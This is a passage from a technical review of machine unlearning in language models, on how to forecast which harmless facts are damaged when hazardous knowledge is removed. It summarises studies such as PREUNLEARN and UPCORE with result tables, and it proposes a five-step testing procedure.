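If overlap causes the damage, a metric should include questions at several degrees of overlap with the forget set and report the loss at each. SUITE does this best because it separates overlap in meaning, form and wording, and uses free-form answers. RippleBench has far more questions and covers the right subject, but it is multiple-choice and measures only closeness of meaning. Adjacent questions are a good supplement if the developer reports the share of complete failures. The MMLU average and perplexity on general text are useful mainly for detecting collapse.

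None of these metrics measures overlap inside the model under test. In SUITE, a different language model proposed the tiers and people corrected them. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a developer unlearning a single model could use that model to choose the topics. Since closeness in meaning is an imperfect guide to overlap, a flat curve on SUITE could mean that overlap doesn't matter or that the tiers rank it badly. A direct test would sort the same questions by their overlap in the original model and check whether that order matches the losses better than the order by meaning.

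## Can the damage be forecast before the removal is run?

A developer who knew in advance which harmless facts a removal would damage could change the forget set, add those facts to the retain set, or cancel the removal. Researchers can already forecast this damage with some success. But most of the forecasts depend on results from many earlier training runs on the same model, and a developer removing hazardous knowledge for the first time won't have those.

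### Forecasting from the texts alone

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, made the most direct attempt to predict, from the texts alone, how much removing one set of texts would harm another. They first ran the removal 600 times to collect examples.

They split Wikipedia articles into passages and used a small separate network to turn each passage into an embedding, a vector that reflects its meaning. A clustering algorithm sorted the embeddings into ten topics. From each topic they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages, 100 sets in all. They removed each forget set from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three methods, gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own output after lowering the scores of the words it should forget.

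The damage shrank with distance from the forget set but still reached other topics. Under gradient ascent, Llama's perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.42 times on other topics. The order was the same for every model and method. The size of the effect ranged from 12.85 times on the forget set for Qwen under gradient ascent to between 1.05 and 1.65 times under NPO and UNDIAL. Such small increases suggest that these two methods removed little.

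To check that higher perplexity meant lost knowledge, the team wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and put them to Llama before and after gradient ascent:

| Passages | Perplexity (times original) | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Accuracy fell in the same order as perplexity rose, but the drops in accuracy on the same topic and on other topics differed by less than one point. A perplexity forecast may therefore exaggerate how much more the removal damages knowledge of the nearest facts. The team ran this check on only one of the six combinations of model and method.

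#### The collateral damage ratio

A stronger removal usually does more damage everywhere, so Su and colleagues predict the damage relative to the forgetting. For a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$, the collateral damage ratio is

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)},$$

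where PPL is perplexity. Suppose that unlearning raises perplexity from 10 to 40 on the forget set and from 12 to 24 on some harmless passages. The ratio is $\log 2 / \log 4 = 0.5$, so the harmless passages suffered half as much as the target. A ratio of 0 means no damage, and a ratio above 1 means that the harmless passages suffered more than the target did.

The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, so for one small step of gradient ascent, the update formula predicts how much log perplexity rises on other text relative to its rise on the text being forgotten. Llama's average results under gradient ascent, with no retain set to protect other knowledge, correspond to ratios of about 0.81 for text on the same topic and 0.54 for text on other topics.

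The ratio is unreliable when the model has forgotten little. If perplexity on the forget set rises by only 5 per cent, a 1 per cent change on the evaluation set, which random variation between runs could easily cause, shifts the ratio by 0.2.

#### How well the forecasts worked

Each forecast starts from 80 numbers that describe a pair of sets. Some, such as the length of the passages, the variety of the words and how tightly the embeddings cluster, describe a single set. Others, such as the distance between the sets' average embeddings, compare the two.

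The team trained three kinds of predictor on these numbers. Ridge regression computes a weighted sum of the numbers and penalises large weights. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

A useful forecast has to work on topics that the predictor has never seen the model forget. The team therefore left out each of nine topics in turn, trained on forget sets from the other eight, and tested on the one left out. They kept the tenth topic for a final test. The scores below are values of $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average:

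| Model | Method | Nine topics, each left out in turn | Tenth topic, best predictor | Tenth topic, predictor that did best on the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama | NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Llama | UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Qwen | Gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | NPO | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Qwen | UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

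NPO was the hardest method to predict overall, although on Llama's first nine topics it was no harder than gradient ascent. Its ratios might be noisy because it caused little forgetting, but UNDIAL also changed the models little and was the easiest to predict.

The last column shows how well the predictor that did best on the old topics forecasts a new one. This is the fairest guide to what a developer could expect, because nobody knows beforehand which predictor will do best on a new topic. These forecasts explain between 50 and 87 per cent of the variation. The choice of predictor matters a great deal for Qwen under gradient ascent, where XGBoost did almost as well as the random forest on the nine old topics but scored only 0.26 on the tenth. All of these final scores come from a single topic.

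A developer may care more about which sets will be damaged most than about the exact amount of damage. Su and colleagues tested how well predictors order the sets using rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is exactly right, but they report two sets of results that don't match. In one, the best predictors reach 0.93 for gradient ascent, between 0.86 and 0.90 for UNDIAL, and at least 0.51 for NPO. In the other, which covers only Llama, the correlations are 0.541 for gradient ascent, 0.557 for NPO and 0.591 for UNDIAL. The higher figures are more consistent with the $R^2$ scores, because an $R^2$ above 0.8 requires an ordinary correlation of about 0.9 between predictions and results. The lower ones could still be right if most of the fit came from a minority of badly damaged pairs and the order among the rest was close to random.

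### Does this test overlap inside the model?

In the ridge regression, the strongest feature by far was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. The further apart the sets were, the less damage the removal did. On its own, this kind of distance gave rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.60 on Llama, while all 80 features together gave 0.54 to 0.59.

This result is weaker support for the interference account than it looks, because the embeddings came from the small separate network, not from Llama or Qwen. It shows that similar texts are damaged together, but not that this happens to texts whose representations overlap in the target model. The two kinds of similarity can differ. A ranking by meaning would put an English sentence about Paris closer to its Russian version than to an English sentence about Madrid, but Sondej and Yang measured the reverse order.

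The choice of passages also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The same network supplied both the topics and the distances, so the topics were bound to be well separated by the measure used for prediction. The team then discarded every passage that did not fit clearly into one of the ten topics. For hazardous biology, the passages that matter most are probably ones that don't fit clearly, such as articles on vaccines or medical chemistry that share some content with the forget set. Each prediction also covers a set of 50 passages, so it doesn't show which facts within a topic the model will lose.

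The predictors also had to be trained on 90 finished removals for each combination of model and method. To forecast the damage from removing virology with such a predictor, a developer would first have to remove 90 other things from copies of the model. That might be worthwhile for a company that handles many removal requests, but hardly for a single removal of hazardous knowledge. A predictor trained on one model might work on another, which would avoid the extra removals, but Su and colleagues did not test that. They also did not test RMU or the WMDP benchmark, and they caution that methods like RMU, which act on representations, may behave differently.

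### Measurements taken from the model itself

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *UPCORE*, found that unlearning a topic tended to do more damage when the model's activations for the questions it was meant to forget were more widely spread. They measured this spread for each topic in Llama-3.1-8B, then unlearned the topic and scored the model's remaining usefulness. The correlation between spread and remaining usefulness across topics was −0.71. One of their data sets had only seven topics, so the correlation may rest on few points.

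A more varied forget set spans more directions, so by Dolgova and Stich's proof, removing it puts more of what the model should keep at risk. Measuring the spread of the forget set's activations takes little compute and requires no earlier removals. But the spread is a single number for the whole forget set, so it can indicate that a removal is risky without identifying the knowledge at risk.

Patil and colleagues also reduced the spread by dropping the 10 per cent of forget questions with the most unusual activations, then unlearned the rest. This gave a better balance between forgetting and usefulness than dropping questions at random, whether the unlearning method was gradient ascent, NPO or training to refuse. The model tended to forget the dropped questions too, because unlearning the others also damaged its knowledge of them. With hazardous knowledge, developers would need to check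 this carefully, since an unusual question might concern the rare technique they most want to remove.

Gradients were much worse predictors in the same study. The similarity between a topic's gradients and those of MMLU had a correlation of −0.02 with the fall in MMLU scores. This may be because MMLU is so broad that its average gradient carries little information about any one subject, but the result is still a reason not to rely on gradients to forecast general damage.

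For individual examples, closeness in representation space looks more useful. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compared a language model's answers before and after unlearning, and found that they changed more for retained examples closer to the forget set. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) measured a classifier's accuracy on the 2, 5 and 10 per cent of retained examples closest to the class it had to forget. Under many unlearning methods, this accuracy fell further than overall accuracy did. Ranking examples by closeness requires no earlier removals, but it predicts only the order of the damage, not its size.

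### Forecasting whether the target will leak

Shah and colleagues also trained a predictor to use before unlearning. It forecasts whether a model will still answer a question about the forget set after unlearning, such as one about a Harry Potter character, so it predicts leakage of the target and not harm to neighbouring knowledge. Its inputs are how connected the question is in their network of names, how the question is phrased, the subject, the model's size and the unlearning method.

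The best version reached an AUC of 0.834 on new questions. AUC is the chance that the predictor scores a random question the model answered higher than a random one it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. When the team trained a simpler version on Harry Potter and tested it on United States senators, the AUC was 0.69. The reverse gave 0.65.

Even the AUC of 0.834 partly reflects easy distinctions. A third of the data came from models that had not been through unlearning, which answered more questions, and larger models answered more than smaller ones. The AUC could be much lower for a developer who has already chosen a model and a method and needs to know which facts will leak. Each of the predictor's four measures of connectedness scored only about 0.51 alone. One reason is that connectedness had opposite effects under the two unlearning methods, which partly cancelled when the team pooled the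 results.

### Forecasts of forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers have done more work on forecasting what a model forgets when it learns something new. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected one mistake at a time in two families of language model and checked which of up to 3,600 earlier examples the model then got wrong. Some of the losses were hard to explain. For example, after one model learned the right answer to a question about public relations, it could no longer tell that two questions about losing weight meant the same thing.

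They compared several forecasts. The simplest ignored the new example and counted how often earlier corrections had made the model forget each old one. Another used the overlap between the two examples' representations in the model's final layer, and predicted that the old example's output would change in proportion. A third used a similarity measure trained on records of earlier forgetting, combined with the simple count. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which are high only if the forecast catches most of the forgotten examples and raises few false alarms:

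| Forecast | BART0, last layer trained | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5, last layer trained | FLAN-T5, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past forgetting | 63 | 56 | 60 | 48 |
| Overlap in the final layer | 70 | 43 | 68 | 13 |
| Trained similarity and past forgetting | 79 | 67 | 68 | 52 |

Overlap between representations predicts forgetting well when only the last layer is trained, because overlap in the representations entering that layer should determine how a change spreads. When every layer is trained, overlap at the top of the network doesn't capture most of the change's effects, and it predicts forgetting less accurately than counting past losses does. Ranking neighbours by their final-layer activations could have the same problem, because unlearning usually changes earlier layers.

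The trained forecast has a similar drawback to the *PREUNLEARN* predictors, since it needs records of what the model forgot after many earlier corrections. It also worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of task, where its score for BART0 fell from 75 to 50. It was still useful for choosing which old examples to rehearse. When the team corrected a series of mistakes in BART0, the model lost 9.3 per cent of its earlier correct answers. Rehearsing random old examples reduced the loss to 5.8 per cent, and rehearsing examples chosen using the forecast reduced it to 1.6 per cent.

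#### Some examples are fragile whatever the model learns

In a second study, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned copies of the open model OLMo-7B on 85 whole tasks and measured how much each copy forgot of about 140,000 documents. They recorded the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each document.

A simple model explained more than half of the variation in the table. It gives each task a fixed tendency to cause forgetting and each document a fixed tendency to be forgotten, and predicts each entry as the product of the two. Much of the forgetting therefore depended on how easily a document was forgotten in general, not on its relation to the new task.

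Similarity explained almost none of the forgetting. In the smaller OLMo-1B, the correlation with forgetting was −0.05 for shared words, 0.02 for closeness of representations and 0.06 for the product of gradients. Jin and Ren also multiplied each document's gradient by the actual change in the weights, which would give the forgetting exactly if the loss were linear in the weights. The correlation was −0.003, so this linear approximation clearly failed over a full run of fine-tuning.

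These results weaken the case for any forecast based on overlap, but they may not fully apply to unlearning. Most pairs of a task and a web document are barely related, so the study included few of the close neighbours that unlearning damages most. The fine-tuning also taught correct answers, whereas gradient ascent trains the model against them.

To forecast the effect of a new task, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on 30 random examples and estimated the rest from the table of earlier runs. With an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B, this gave an F1 score of 58, compared with 6 for random guessing. The score was about 44 on less familiar kinds of task. They took the 30 measurements either after a complete trial run or after the first tenth of the training steps. Rehearsing the documents picked out by the early forecast reduced forgetting significantly in three of their set-ups. Choosing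 documents by gradient products did no better than choosing at random.

#### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that forgetting can be predicted without old data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on inputs from the new task. In a small image classifier, this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting across training methods and settings, compared with at most 58 per cent for the size of the change in the weights and at most 55 per cent for the change in activations. In language models with about 3 billion weights, the divergence explained 71 per cent.

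They also tested whether a smaller divergence would reduce forgetting. In the small classifier, several sets of labels were equally correct, so they could work out which set would change the model's output least. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than any other method they tried.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reported a weaker relationship. The correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

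Divergence can be measured only after the model has been at least partly trained, so it is not strictly a forecast. It also gives one figure for all forgetting and doesn't identify the facts at risk. It is harder to interpret in unlearning, which is meant to change the model's output on the forget set by a large amount. The finding might help in choosing between two methods that forget equally well, by favoring the one that changes the model's output less, but nobody appears to have tested this on hazardous knowledge.

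### A procedure that the evidence supports

None of these studies tested a complete forecasting procedure on hazardous knowledge. Together they support something like the following, which needs no earlier removals:

1. List harmless questions that are close to the forget set in topic, and others that share its sentence forms, because questions with the same form can suffer more than questions on a related subject. Add a random sample of general knowledge.
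2. Put the questions to the original model in several wordings. Drop those it can't answer, and mark those it answers only some of the time, since weakly held facts are probably more fragile.
3. Score each remaining question by the closeness of its text to the forget set and by the overlap of its gradient with the unlearning update.
4. Run the chosen unlearning method briefly on a copy of the model, measure the damage to the same questions, and revise the ranking.
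5. After the full removal, test the highest-ranked questions and a random sample of the others, using free-form answers.

To compute the gradient score in the third step, the developer can take one tiny step of the unlearning method on a copy of the model and record how much the loss rises on each question, much as Dolgova and Stich did with images. This avoids storing billions of numbers for every question. For gradient ascent, *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses the update formula's approximation to estimate how unlearning one set of data affects another.

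The ranking should include gradients because related facts often have similar ones, as *UIPE* (2025) notes. It shouldn't rely on them alone, because they performed poorly in the studies by Patil and colleagues and by Jin and Ren. In model editing, they also predicted wanted changes better than damage. A single step also can't show the effect of the retain set. For example, the gradient of RMU's retain term is zero at the start because the activations have not yet moved.

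The short trial fills this gap, and early results do seem informative. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts the outcome of fine-tuning from a brief test run, reports that an early drop on an unrelated task helps predict the final result. A reasonable starting length for the trial is the first tenth of training, as in Jin and Ren's work. But damage can also appear late, as it did with LLMU in Ko and colleagues' experiment, so the developer should repeat the measurements during the full run and stop if the damage starts to increase.

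A short trial may also show a different kind of damage from the full removal. According to *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning quickly stops a model from using old rules in its output, but the model's internal representation of those rules degrades only after much longer training. Early losses may therefore be mostly suppression, which further training might reverse, and a trial could end before the model starts to lose the knowledge itself.

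The random sample in the last step shows how much damage the ranking missed. Suppose a developer lists 2,000 questions and tests the 200 ranked highest, along with 200 chosen at random from the other 1,800. If the model can no longer answer 60 of the first group and 10 of the second, it has probably lost the answers to about 90 of the 1,800. The ranking therefore missed most of the damage, finding 60 of roughly 150 lost answers, even though the rate of loss was six times as high in the top group (30 per cent) as in the random sample (5 per cent).
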